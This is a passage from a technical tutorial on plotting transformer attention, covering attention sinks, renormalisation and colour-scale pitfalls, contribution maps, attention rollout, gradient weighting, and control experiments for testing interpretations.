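$$\alpha'_{ij}=\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-m_i}$$

As in the eviction example, $\alpha'_{ij}$ is the weight the head would give with the same queries and keys if it couldn't attend to BOS. The model never used these weights, but they show how the head divides the attention it gives to the words. Renormalising preserves the ranking of words within each row, so it doesn't affect claims about which word gets the most weight.

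In the row for "fraud", the result is the same as for eviction, with 0.30 for "resigned" as a whole, 0.27 for the comma and 0.20 for "minister". The table compares this head with an invented dormant head on the same text.

| Head | BOS | minister | All other tokens | minister, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the example | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Dormant | 0.98 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.60 |

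"Minister" has a fifth as much raw weight in the dormant head as in the other head, but three times as much renormalised weight. A reader comparing the two renormalised maps would pick the dormant head as the one that tracks the minister.

The same thing can happen when an author compares one head on two texts. If an edit to the sentence raises BOS from 0.70 to 0.90 and lowers "minister" from 0.06 to 0.04, the renormalised weight on "minister" doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. The head then looks more focused in the figure, although it has become less active.

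Renormalising does more harm when the sink is larger. In the ungated model that Qiu and colleagues measured, it would multiply the other weights by about 1.9 if the first token took its average share of attention, and by 5.9 in layer 21. In the gated version, the factor in that layer is 1.04, so renormalising hardly changes the other weights.

Under a causal mask, renormalising also distorts the top of the map. The first row's only cell is BOS on itself, so removing the BOS column leaves zero divided by zero. The second row keeps one of its two cells, which always becomes 1.00. In the five-token map used earlier to measure sinks, the weight of "The" on itself rises from 0.30 to 1.00 and becomes the darkest cell in the figure. The column sum for "The" rises from 0.70 to 1.69 and is now larger than the sum for "minister", which rises from 0.90 to 1.46. Leaving out the first few rows avoids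 most of this distortion.

If the figure averages over heads, the result depends on whether the averaging comes before or after renormalising. Renormalising the two heads in the table first and then averaging gives "minister" 0.40. Averaging first gives BOS 0.84 and "minister" 0.036, which renormalises to 0.225. Averaging first is better because it weights each head by the attention it gives to words, while renormalising first lets a dormant head count as much as an active one.

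Rounding the weights before renormalising can distort them further. If the software saved the dormant head's weights to two decimal places, "minister" would become 0.01 and the six other words and pieces, at about 0.001 each, would become zero. Dividing by the sum of the remaining weights would then give "minister" a weight of 1.00.

### Showing how much is missing

Multiplying a renormalised weight by $1-m_i$ gives back the raw weight, so an author who renormalises should print the removed weight $m_i$ beside each row, such as "0.70 removed" or "0.98 removed". In the row with 0.70 removed, a renormalised weight of 0.20 has a raw weight of 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, and in the row with 0.98 removed, 0.60 has a raw weight of 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012. In a map with many rows, a narrow bar beside each row can show $m_i$ instead.

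Another option is to fade each row according to the weight it lost, $m_i$. If the map uses a single colour on white and each row has opacity $1-m_i$, the darkness of a cell becomes $\alpha'_{ij}(1-m_i)$, which is the raw weight, so the fading undoes the renormalisation. Fading adds information only if the map shows the two quantities separately, for example with hue for the renormalised weight and opacity for the share that remains. Such maps are harder to read, so printing $m_i$ is usually better.

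An author can also leave out rows that have too little weight left. Vig and Belinkov did this when they calculated entropy, the only step for which they report renormalising. They excluded tokens that gave more than 90% of their attention to the first token, so that the small remainder would not have a disproportionate influence. This cutoff limits the renormalising factor to 10, and it would remove the dormant head's row and keep the other. Its drawback is its sharpness, since a row with 0.89 on the first token stays in with its remaining weights multiplied by about nine, while a row with 0.91 is left out. Excluded rows should be marked in a heat map so that readers don't take them for rows with no attention.

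Plotting software may have a similar check that is too weak for this purpose. The display code in Captum, an attribution toolkit, warns when it divides scores by a number smaller than 0.00001. The dormant head's remaining 0.02 is 2,000 times larger, so the same check on an attention row would not trigger a warning.

### Keeping the column without its colour

An author can also keep the column but grey it out, leave it out of the colour scale and print its value in each cell. The other cells keep their raw weights, the row still visibly sums to 1, and the scale no longer has to extend to 0.70. Schuff and colleagues found that readers tend to rate a word lower when other words in the sentence are darker. Greying out the sink may also reduce this effect, although nobody seems to have tested it.

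Plain grey is a risky choice for such a column because it may already have a meaning. In the maps Ruiz made with CircuitsVis, an open-source plotting library, grey marks the cells that the causal mask blocks. Diagonal hatching avoids the confusion. The method also needs room for the numbers, so it works better when the mapped text is a sentence than when it is a page.

For chat models, whose templates can add a dozen special tokens, it may be more practical to sum the weights of all special tokens into one column. Each row still sums to 1, and the words take up most of the figure. If 12 of the 60 tokens in a text belong to the template, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives this column 0.20, and that share grows with the number of tokens in the column. The caption should list the tokens in this column. "Special tokens" is a better label than "sink" because some template markers carry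 information about the request or the reply.

Grouping can also hide a finding if the groups are too broad. Ruiz divided PaliGemma2's input into image tokens, the BOS token and the remaining text, and summed the attention between these regions into a 3 × 3 table. Keeping BOS separate revealed how much the text attends to it. If he had counted BOS as part of the text, the table would only have shown that the text attends mostly to text.

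### Changing the colour scale

A colour scale can reduce the sink's effect without removing anything. The table shows how dark some cells from the two heads would look on four scales, as a percentage of full intensity. The logarithmic scale runs from 0.001 to 1. The last scale leaves out BOS and gives full intensity to the largest remaining weight in each row.

| Cell | Weight | Linear up to 0.70 | Clipped at 0.10 | Logarithmic | Separate scale per row |
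|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS, example head | 0.70 | 100 | 100 | 95 | – |
| comma, example head | 0.08 | 11 | 80 | 63 | 100 |
| minister, example head | 0.06 | 9 | 60 | 59 | 75 |
| fraud, example head | 0.02 | 3 | 20 | 43 | 25 |
| minister, dormant head | 0.012 | 2 | 12 | 36 | 100 |

Clipping gives full intensity to every weight above a limit. Colours below the limit remain proportional to the weights, so "minister" is still five times as dark in the example head as in the dormant one. With a limit of 0.10, a word with a weight of 0.12 would look exactly like BOS, so the top of the colour bar should read "0.10 or more". A limit just above the largest weight on an ordinary word keeps all the words distinguishable.

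A logarithmic scale shows ratios, so doubling a weight always darkens a cell by the same amount. It also partly reverses the softmax, because the logarithm of a weight is the attention score minus a constant for the row:

$$\ln\alpha_{ij}=s_{ij}-\ln\sum_{l\le i}\exp(s_{il})$$

This makes the scale useful for finding faint structure, but small weights also look substantial. In the table, "fraud" has a thirty-fifth of BOS's weight and almost half its darkness. The effect depends heavily on the scale's lower limit. If the limit were one millionth instead of 0.001, "fraud" would be at 72% and BOS at 97%, and nearly the whole map would be dark. Readers also can't judge a split word's total weight from the colours of its pieces, because logarithms don't add up the way weights do.

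Giving each row its own colour scale has the same effect as renormalising, but it is easier to miss. In the last column of the table, the dormant head's "minister" is as dark as any cell can be. Because the numbers haven't changed, even a careful caption may not mention the scaling. Separate scales for each head cause the same problem between heads. They are reasonable when a reader only needs the shape of each pattern, as in a grid of thumbnails, but any comparison between rows or heads needs a single scale.

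Vig and Belinkov gave each part-of-speech map its own colour scale and wrote "Scales vary by tag" in the captions. Each map compares 144 heads on one part of speech, and a common scale would have left the maps for rare parts of speech almost blank. Because the scales differ, the colour for nouns cannot be compared with the colour for determiners.

Interactive tools make these changes harder to track. Ruiz built a module with a contrast slider and says in the text that he turned it up to see which image tokens BOS attended to, because the weights were otherwise too small to see. A screenshot from such a tool preserves the colours but not necessarily the slider's setting, so the caption has to give it.

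### What tools and published figures do

BertViz, a visualisation tool by Jesse Vig, draws attention as lines between tokens. Its documentation describes filters for layers, heads and sentence pairs but none for special tokens, so a BERT figure made with its sample code includes [CLS] and [SEP]. The tool accepts any weights in the right format, so an author can hide a column by editing the weights first, and the resulting figure would not show the change.

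exBERT, a later tool for exploring BERT and GPT-2, does offer a switch. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2020), in *EXBERT*, explain that it hides the special tokens and renormalises the other weights to make subtle patterns easier to see. In the README for the code, however, Hoover and colleagues describe it only as a way to toggle the visibility of attention to [CLS] and [SEP]. Someone who relies on the README would not expect the other lines to change when they use it. *Opening the Black Box* (2023), a study of BERT on tasks other than language, adopted the method for its visualisations and reports both the hiding and the renormalising.

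A switch that hides only special tokens leaves sinks on other tokens visible. In a model without BOS, the sink on the first word stays in the figure. In BERT's deepest layers, where many heads attend heavily to full stops and commas, hiding [SEP] can make the attention to punctuation look like a meaningful result. If a row has weights of 0.60 on [SEP], 0.30 on a comma and 0.10 on all the words together, renormalising after hiding [SEP] raises the comma to 0.75.

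Some smaller tools hide the first token by position instead. att_viz has a setting that ignores attention to the first token, with no default, so users must choose a value every time. Attention Viewer has a similar option for plotting and can also save the collected weights to a file, which an author could use to work out how much the figure leaves out. With either tool, it is up to the author to tell readers about the setting.

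*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a more recent tool introduced for studying heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, colours each token by the largest weight it gives to any other position. If that maximum includes BOS, the darkest tokens will often be the ones for which the head is dormant. In the two heads above, "fraud" would have a value of 0.98 in the dormant head and 0.70 in the other. If the maximum excludes BOS, the values would be 0.012 and 0.08, so "fraud" would be darker in the second head. Users can check whether BOS is included by hovering over a token, which displays the positions it attends to.

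Published figures don't always show how much they omit. Clark and colleagues show a BERT head in which prepositions attend to their objects, and they note in the caption that they left out attention to [SEP] "for clarity". Readers can't tell whether that was 10% or 90% of the head's attention. The researchers also ignored [SEP] and [CLS] when they scored how often each head picks the right word, and they report that this made no significant difference to most heads' accuracy. That check is more helpful than the caption because it tests whether the omission affects the conclusion.

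### Should authors exclude special tokens at all?

Many studies look only at attention between words. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) questioned this practice in *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT. They argued that if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs, such studies can't justify conclusions drawn from attention between words alone.

Rogers and colleagues give an example from grammar. Researchers had failed to find complete sentence structures in the attention between words, but Rogers and colleagues suggest that part of the structure may be stored in [CLS], which BERT uses to represent the whole sentence. If so, the negative result would come from excluding [CLS] rather than from the model. They also cite evidence that after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, both [CLS] and [SEP] receive a lot of attention,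 in amounts that depend on the task. So even if [SEP] is idle in the original BERT, we can't assume that it is idle in a fine-tuned version.

The usual reply is that attention to these tokens is a no-op. This reply is strong for the BOS token in a model with a causal mask, because hiding that token's column can't hide a route for information to travel between words.

But a token can matter without carrying any information about the text. Evicting the first tokens ruined Llama-2-13B's output because it changed the attention weights on all the other tokens. Zhu and colleagues tested a milder change, ZeroTuning, which rescales how much attention each head gives to the first token. With ZeroTuning, average accuracy was 1.4 points higher in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4 points lower in Qwen3-VL-8B than with the same prompting method alone. Scores varied by one to two points between runs, so neither result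 is very firm.

These facts support hiding the BOS column as long as the figure gives its share of the attention. The column's content is the same for every text, but its weight shows how active the head is, and renormalising without comment loses that information. Rogers and colleagues' objection applies fully to such unreported renormalisation, but hardly applies when the column is hatched and its values are printed.

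The no-op reply is much weaker for tokens that can gather information, including [CLS] and [SEP] in BERT, BOS in PaliGemma2, chat-template markers and punctuation. Before leaving these out, an author needs evidence from the model in the figure, such as the replacement tests described earlier for commas and newlines. A map of contributions, which also accounts for the value vectors, can give a first indication.

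An apparently meaningless word can carry information that a head uses. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in an unrelated phrase about having a laugh. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The head seems to respond to a country that doesn't match the others. Hiding the "a" column as a likely sink would have removed the one cell that led to this explanation.

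## Plotting contributions instead of attention weights

An author can also keep every column and plot each token's contribution to the head's output, which depends on both the attention weight and the length of the vector the head copies from that token. A sink with a short vector then appears pale. Contribution maps show what a head adds better than attention maps do, but sinks don't always disappear from them, and a pale cell can still matter.

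### From weights to contributions

After adding up the weighted value vectors, a head multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W^O$, which converts it to the size that the rest of the model uses. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that the head could just as well apply $W^O$ to each value vector before adding them up, because matrix multiplication is linear:

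$$y_i=\Big(\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W^O=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x_j)=(x_jW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that enters the head at position $j$, $W^V$ is the matrix that produces the value vectors, and $b^V$ is a learned constant that some models leave out. The output $y_i$ is a sum with one term per token. Kobayashi and colleagues measure a token's contribution by the length of its term, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$, which equals the weight times the length of the transformed vector $f(x_j)$. An attention map plots only the weight, so it shows the contributions in the right proportions only if all the transformed vectors are equally long.

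For a whole layer, one has to add the terms from all the heads as vectors before measuring the length. This handles dormant heads better than averaging the weights does. In the earlier example, a comma gets a weight of 0.40 from one head that copies sentiment and from each of eight dormant heads, which supply most of its colour in the averaged map. If the transformed vector has length 1 in the copying head and 0.05 in each dormant head, the copying head contributes a vector of length 0.40, and the eight dormant heads together contribute one of length at most 0.16.

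### The example row

The table adds invented vector lengths to the row for "fraud" from the sentence about the minister.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed vector | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 16% |
| The | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2% |
| minister | 0.06 | 2.0 | 0.12 | 27% |
| resign | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 13% |
| ed | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 18% |
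| , | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 9% |
| citing | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 7% |
| fraud | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 9% |

BOS falls from 70% of the weight to about 16% of the total contribution, and "minister" becomes the darkest cell. The comma had four times the weight of "fraud", but the two cells now have the same colour. The two pieces of "resigned" add up to 0.14 if their vectors point the same way and to less if they don't, so merging pieces properly means adding their vectors and then measuring the length of the sum.

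Contributions have no fixed row total (here they sum to 0.45), and it is best not to normalise them. The dormant head from the previous section gives BOS a weight of 0.98 and "minister" 0.012, so with the same vector lengths their contributions are 0.098 and 0.024. On a shared colour scale, the dormant head's whole row is paler than the "minister" cell above, which is correct because the head adds little. Dividing each row by its total would give BOS about three quarters of the dormant head's row, so the sink column would reappear and the reader could no longer see that the head is dormant.

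### The experiment on BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 of the Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had used, which averaged 122 tokens. They computed the rank correlation between the attention weights and the lengths of the corresponding transformed vectors. A value of −1 would mean that a larger weight always goes with a shorter vector, and 0 would mean that the two are unrelated.

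| Token | Correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

[SEP], [CLS] and punctuation dominated the map of weights, but their contributions were generally small. For [SEP], the short vectors mostly cancel out the large weights. This supports the view that attention to [SEP] is a no-op in BERT, which Clark and colleagues supported using gradients.

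Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that BERT reduces the contribution of frequent, uninformative words by shortening their vectors. In a heat map of contributions, a rare word will therefore tend to look darker than a common one with the same attention weight, whatever the sentence is about.

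In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained models to translate German into English, used the maps to guess which German word each English word corresponded to, and compared the guesses with a hand-made alignment. In the best layer, choosing the darkest cell gave an error rate of 29.8% with the attention map and 25.0% with the contribution map. Two programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The best layer for contributions also had the largest average contribution, so a user could have found it without the hand-made alignment.

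### Value vectors at sinks in recent models

Sinks also have short value vectors in models other than BERT. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured five open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The value vector at the first token was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary one in the same head. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token gets an average attention weight of 0.708. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) found that this falls to 0.159 after taking the vectors' lengths into account.

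The same holds for diffusion language models, which start from a text of mask tokens and fill them in over several steps. They have no causal mask, and their sinks move from step to step, often landing on mask tokens. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 sink tokens with 10,000 others in two such models, LLaDA and Dream. The average value vector had length 2.36 at sinks and 7.60 elsewhere in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. A contribution map is especially useful for these models because it doesn't require knowing in advance which column to hide. But the value vectors at sinks are still 0.3 or 0.4 times as long as those elsewhere, so a sink with most of the weight will still be one of the darker cells.

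In models that process images, some image tokens are sinks too, and *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that their value vectors are also much shorter than average. In one of its examples, removing these tokens shifted nearly all of their attention, 0.051 of 0.053, to sinks in the text of the system prompt.

However, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions, and describes only some sinks as "computationally active". A comma that stores the sentiment of a clause could be one of these active sinks.

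A sink can be the largest term in its row even when its value vector is short. Mudarisov and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector and recorded which token had the largest product at each position. In about 51% of heads in Gemma-7B and 60% in Llama-3.2-1B, the sink's was largest more often than the current token's, and more often than those of all other tokens combined. Most heads in Llama-2-7B did not follow this pattern. The measurement leaves out the output matrix, which can stretch some vectors more than others. But one would expect this result in dormant heads, where the other tokens usually get so little weight that their terms are smaller than the sink's, even though its vector is short.

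### Terms that cancel

Lengths ignore direction. If two tokens contribute vectors of equal length that point in opposite directions, both cells are dark although together they add nothing. To account for this, Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure how far each term points in the direction of the head's output:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{y_i\cdot\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)}{\lVert y_i\rVert^2}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert y_i\rVert}\,\cos\big(y_i,f(x_j)\big)$$

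These signed contributions sum to 1 over a row, and a token that works against the output gets a negative value.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, had already proposed a different solution called ALTI. It scores a token by how close its term is to the output, and the score is zero if that distance exceeds the output's length. ALTI measures distance by adding up the absolute differences between coordinates instead of squaring them, because squaring gives too much influence to a few very large coordinates. For example, in a vector with one coordinate of 10 and a hundred of 0.5, the large coordinate makes up 80% of the squared length but only 17% of the sum of absolute values.

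The table compares the three measures on an invented head whose terms all lie along one line, so each term is a single number. The terms add up to 0.08.

| Token | Term | By length | By distance, as in ALTI | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minister | 0.12 | 50% | 50% | 150% |
| citing | −0.08 | 33% | 0% | −100% |
| , | 0.04 | 17% | 50% | 50% |

The length measure gives "citing" a third of the total but doesn't show that it works against the other two. The distance measure gives "citing" no share and rates the comma as highly as "minister", because one falls short of the output by as much as the other overshoots it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone raise a related objection to distance measures, that such measures can't distinguish a term that opposes the output from one that reinforces it. Only the signed measure shows the opposition, but readers have to get used to shares above 100%.

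Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested which measure ranks tokens best in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They set the vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Attention weights gave the poorest ranking. Including the vectors' lengths improved it, and including direction improved it most. The ranking averages each token's scores over all later positions, so the test supports the measure better for whole columns than for single cells.

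Counting a contribution's direction as well as its length doesn't always make a sink look smaller. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone did this, the first token's average fell slightly further in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.159 to 0.142, but rose from 0.147 to 0.243 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They nevertheless write that this signed measure lowers the average in every model. They also print identical figures for the 3-billion and 8-billion models, so one set may be a copying error.

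### Small contributions that matter

Deleting a token can damage the model's output even if the token's cell in a contribution map is pale. Evicting the first tokens ruined Llama-2-13B's output because it rescaled all the other attention weights, which a contribution map doesn't show. The first token's short value vector also has some effect of its own. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone left the weights unchanged and only shrank that vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's text predictions got steadily worse.

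Their explanation starts from the directions of the value vectors. Ordinary tokens' vectors point slightly the same way, with an average cosine of about 0.2, so many small weights can add up to a push unrelated to the text's content. The sink's vector points slightly the other way, with a cosine of about −0.2 to the others, and cancels part of that push. Mudarisov and colleagues found the same opposition in all five of their models. The directions are well supported, but it is less certain that the sink's vector exists to cancel the push.

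If the sink's vector points partly against those of the other tokens, a head's output can be shortest before all its weight is on the sink. For example, if the sink's vector has length 0.2, and the weighted average of the other vectors has length 1 and a cosine of −0.2 with it, the output has length 0.20 at a sink weight of 1.00 but 0.185 at 0.93. The difference is small, but it means that a slightly darker BOS cell does not prove that the head is slightly less active.

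In another version of the removal test, Cunningham and Muça Cirone didn't protect the sinks. Deleting the tokens with the lowest scores then harmed Qwen3-8B early on. That model has several sinks, and most of the measures had rated some of them as unimportant.

### Adding the residual stream and other layers

A contribution map of one head leaves out the residual stream, the vector at each position to which the layers add their outputs. The contributions in the row for "fraud" sum to 0.45, so if that vector has length 10, they can change it by no more than 4.5%. In a 2021 follow-up, Kobayashi's group counted the existing vector as part of the token's contribution to itself, which is on the diagonal of the map, and also accounted for the normalisation that follows. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) report in *GlobEnc* that the diagonal then dominates, because BERT preserves its vectors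 more than it mixes them.

To trace influence back to the input tokens, one has to combine layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout for this. It averages the weights over heads into a matrix $\bar A_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, assumes that half of each vector comes from the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A_\ell=0.5\,\bar A_\ell+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

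The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual stream. Multiplying the matrices adds up all the paths from an input token to a final position.

Rollout makes the sink problem worse in a model with a causal mask. Suppose BOS gets 0.70 of the attention from every later position in every layer. After rollout halves the attention weights, each layer passes 0.35 of a position's share to BOS, and BOS never passes anything back because it can attend only to itself. The other tokens keep 0.65 of their share at each layer, so after 12 layers they have $0.65^{12}$, or about 0.6%, and BOS has 99.4%. A rollout map of such a model would be one black column. *Quantifying Attention Flow* tracks attention and the residual stream but not the other operations in a layer, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads influence, not of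 how the model's vectors change.

The natural improvement is to multiply matrices of contributions instead of weights. Modarressi and colleagues tried several versions of this on BERT models fine-tuned for three classification tasks. They compared each version's ranking of the input tokens with a gradient-based ranking. The table gives the average rank correlation.

| Quantity combined across layers | Film reviews | Inference between sentences | Hate speech |
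|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, half residual (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Contributions by length | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Contributions and the actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same and the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same and both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Vector lengths and the actual residual account for most of the improvement. But including only one of a layer's two normalisation steps eliminated the agreement with the gradient ranking, so covering more of the model doesn't necessarily make a method more accurate. The gradient ranking is also only an estimate of importance. GlobEnc leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward networks, which are nonlinear and so can't be split into one term per token. That is a serious gap for factual questions, since Meng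 and colleagues recovered more of the answer from feed-forward outputs than from attention outputs at the subject token.

ALTI combines its distance-based scores across layers in the same way. Ferrando and colleagues tested it by deleting the tokens it ranked highest and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. ALTI beat the gradient-based methods in every combination of three models and four datasets, by small margins on short sentences and larger ones on long reviews. Both ALTI and GlobEnc were tested on BERT and close relatives of it, so neither result shows how well these methods handle the much stronger first-token sinks of a current chat model.

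### Weighting attention by its gradient

A contribution map shows how much a token adds to a vector, but not whether the addition affects the answer. Rollout has the same limitation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout produces the same scores whichever answer the model gives.

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of a chosen output $F$ with respect to that weight. By the same reasoning as for BERT's gradients earlier, the product is

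$$\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial\alpha_{ij}}=g_i\cdot(\alpha_{ij}\,v_j)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of $F$ with respect to the head's output before the output matrix. The right-hand side is the token's contribution again, but it counts only the part that points in a direction to which the output is sensitive. If $g_i$ has length 1, a contribution of length 0.12 with a cosine of 0.1 to $g_i$ scores 0.012, while one of length 0.06 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.054. The gradient also takes the later layers into account, including their feed-forward networks.

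However, the score is an estimate for small changes. If the model's probability for its answer is already close to 1, the gradient of that probability can be close to zero for every token, including those that made the probability high. Using the answer's logit (its value before the softmax) as $F$ usually avoids this.

### Colour scales for contributions

Authors often print an attention map and a contribution map side by side to show that the sink is gone. Cunningham and Muça Cirone do this with a scale from 0 to 1 for attention and from −0.01 to 0.15 for contributions. A value of 0.15 is therefore pale in the attention map and at full intensity in the contribution map, so readers can compare the patterns in the two maps but not the shades. Different scales are hard to avoid here because these contributions sum to 1 over all the heads in a layer. With 32 heads, each row of a head's map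 sums to only about 0.03 on average.

The lower limit of −0.01 also gives strongly negative contributions the same colour as slightly negative ones, which hides the opposition that the signed measure was designed to show. A scale with white at zero, different colours for positive and negative values, and the same range on both sides would keep that opposition visible.

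## Testing a reading and writing the caption

A dark cell supports a claim about a text only if the corresponding cell would be paler for other texts. It supports a claim about the model's behaviour only if changing the attention changes the output. An author can test both, but should first write down which result would refute the reading, because almost any pattern seems to fit once the results are in.

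Guesses about attention often fail. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, made a numerical prediction before each experiment on a small model that answers multiple-choice questions. Of the 12 predictions they could score, 9 failed. For example, they expected attention to the names of the answer options to matter in the first third of the layers, but it mattered in the middle layers.

### Seven controls

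| Control | Result that refutes the reading | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change the content words and keep the delimiters | The cell is just as dark with unrelated words | One run per sentence, plus the work of writing matching sentences |
| Put filler in front of the text | The first column stays dark and the word that used to be there turns pale | One run, but the filler changes the context |
| Respell a word so that it splits differently | The word's total weight rises and falls with its number of pieces | A few runs, but the model may not recognise an unusual split |
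| Use a content-free input | The cell is just as dark when a neutral word replaces the one that attends to it | Part of a run |
| Compare with the average for the same class of token | The weight is within the usual range | One run for each of many texts |
| Replace the position's content | The output stays the same, or a replacement elsewhere changes it as much | Access to the model's vectors, and a suitable second text |
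| Block attention to the position | The output stays the same, or blocking another position changes it as much | Access to the attention scores during the run, and a choice of layers |

Replacing content and blocking attention intervene in the model's computation, so they can show what the output depends on, whereas the other controls show only what the attention weight depends on.

### Changing the text

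An author could test the comma in the sentence about the minister by keeping it and changing every content word, as in "The gardener whistled, holding flowers". If the comma still gets about 0.08, its colour depends little on the meaning of the clause. To test the verb, changing only the verb is better. If other verbs split into two pieces also get 0.09, the head isn't responding specifically to the resignation.

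Placing filler before the text tests whether a dark first word is a sink. The filler should be ordinary, varied text, because repeated tokens can share the role of the sink. Even meaningless filler affects the model somewhat. When Peng and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token and used eight copies of each text's first word or piece instead of one, the loss on the rest of the text rose from 2.79 to 2.90.

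Zheng, Lin and colleagues (*Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, 2026) changed tokens' positions without adding any text. They studied a model that controls a simulated robot and plans 50 actions at a time, with one token per action. Earlier researchers had called the first and last action tokens sinks because they received extra attention. In the lowest layer, these two tokens together had 0.072 of the attention among action tokens at the start of planning, compared with an even share of 0.040. When two tokens from the middle were given the first and last positions, the original pair's share fell to 0.032 and the middle pair's rose to 0.070, so the attention followed the positions rather than the actions.

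Changing positions in one layer isn't always enough. Halfway through planning, removing the position signal in layer 12 alone barely changed the pair's share, from 0.157 to 0.154. When Zheng and colleagues also removed it from the action tokens in all earlier layers, the share fell to 0.040. Filler avoids this problem because it shifts the positions in every layer.

To test whether a word is dark because it has several pieces, the author can respell it by feeding the model a different split of the same word or a synonym with fewer pieces. Unusual splits are risky because the model may not recognise the word, as with "advance" + "d" in Llama-2-7B. Respelling also makes it harder to copy vectors between two runs, because the positions no longer line up. When Khan and colleagues exchanged the names of answer options, only 86% had the same number of tokens as the names they replaced.

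### Comparing with a baseline

A content-free input shows how much attention a token gets when there is nothing to look for. In *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) ranked documents by the attention they receive from a search query. They ran the model again with "N/A" as the query and subtracted the resulting weights from the original ones. The "N/A" weights included strong attention to punctuation and other tokens irrelevant to the search. The second run added only about 30% to the computation, because the software can reuse the documents' vectors.

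In *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026), Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues tested how well the subtraction removes the effect of position by shuffling the documents and comparing the scores from the different orders. In Gemma-3-4B, on one set of scientific documents, the subtraction raised the rank correlation between orders from 0.285 to 0.485, so much of the effect of position remains.

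The subtraction can also remove real information if the control input still has content. In one benchmark, a long description of the user accompanied each query. When this description stayed in the "N/A" control run, Gemma-3-4B's ranking quality fell from 0.578 without subtraction to 0.275 with it. When Karypis and colleagues removed the description from the control run as well, it rose to 0.825.

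For the row labelled "fraud", the control is to replace "fraud" with a neutral word and leave everything before it unchanged. If the neutral word also gives the verb a weight of 0.09, that weight doesn't depend on the accusation.

Comparing a token with others of its class instead shows whether, for example, this comma is unusual for a comma. The simplest version compares the share of attention a class receives with its share of the tokens. In Khan and colleagues' model, each answer option has a marker token, a name and a description. An option's own name and description made up 2.5% of the tokens, but in six layers the name alone received 12.3% of the marker's attention on average. Attention this far above its baseline can still be unnecessary for the behaviour the researchers were studying, as it was in layers 5 and 6, two of those six.

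### Replacing content and blocking attention

An intervention needs a control of its own. Zheng and colleagues replaced the directions of the value vectors at the robot's first and last action tokens with those from another scene, which lowered the success rate by 3.6 percentage points. The same replacement at two tokens near the start of the plan lowered it by 28.4 points. Without the second result, it would be hard to tell whether 3.6 points is a lot. The comparison isn't perfect, because the robot carries out only the first five actions of each plan, which would include both comparison actions but never the last one. The choice of the other scene also matters, since three scenes gave losses between 3.2 and 7.2 points.

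The experimenter blocks attention by setting the chosen scores to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later tokens. Researchers call this an attention knockout, and *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) credits the method to Geva and colleagues (2023).

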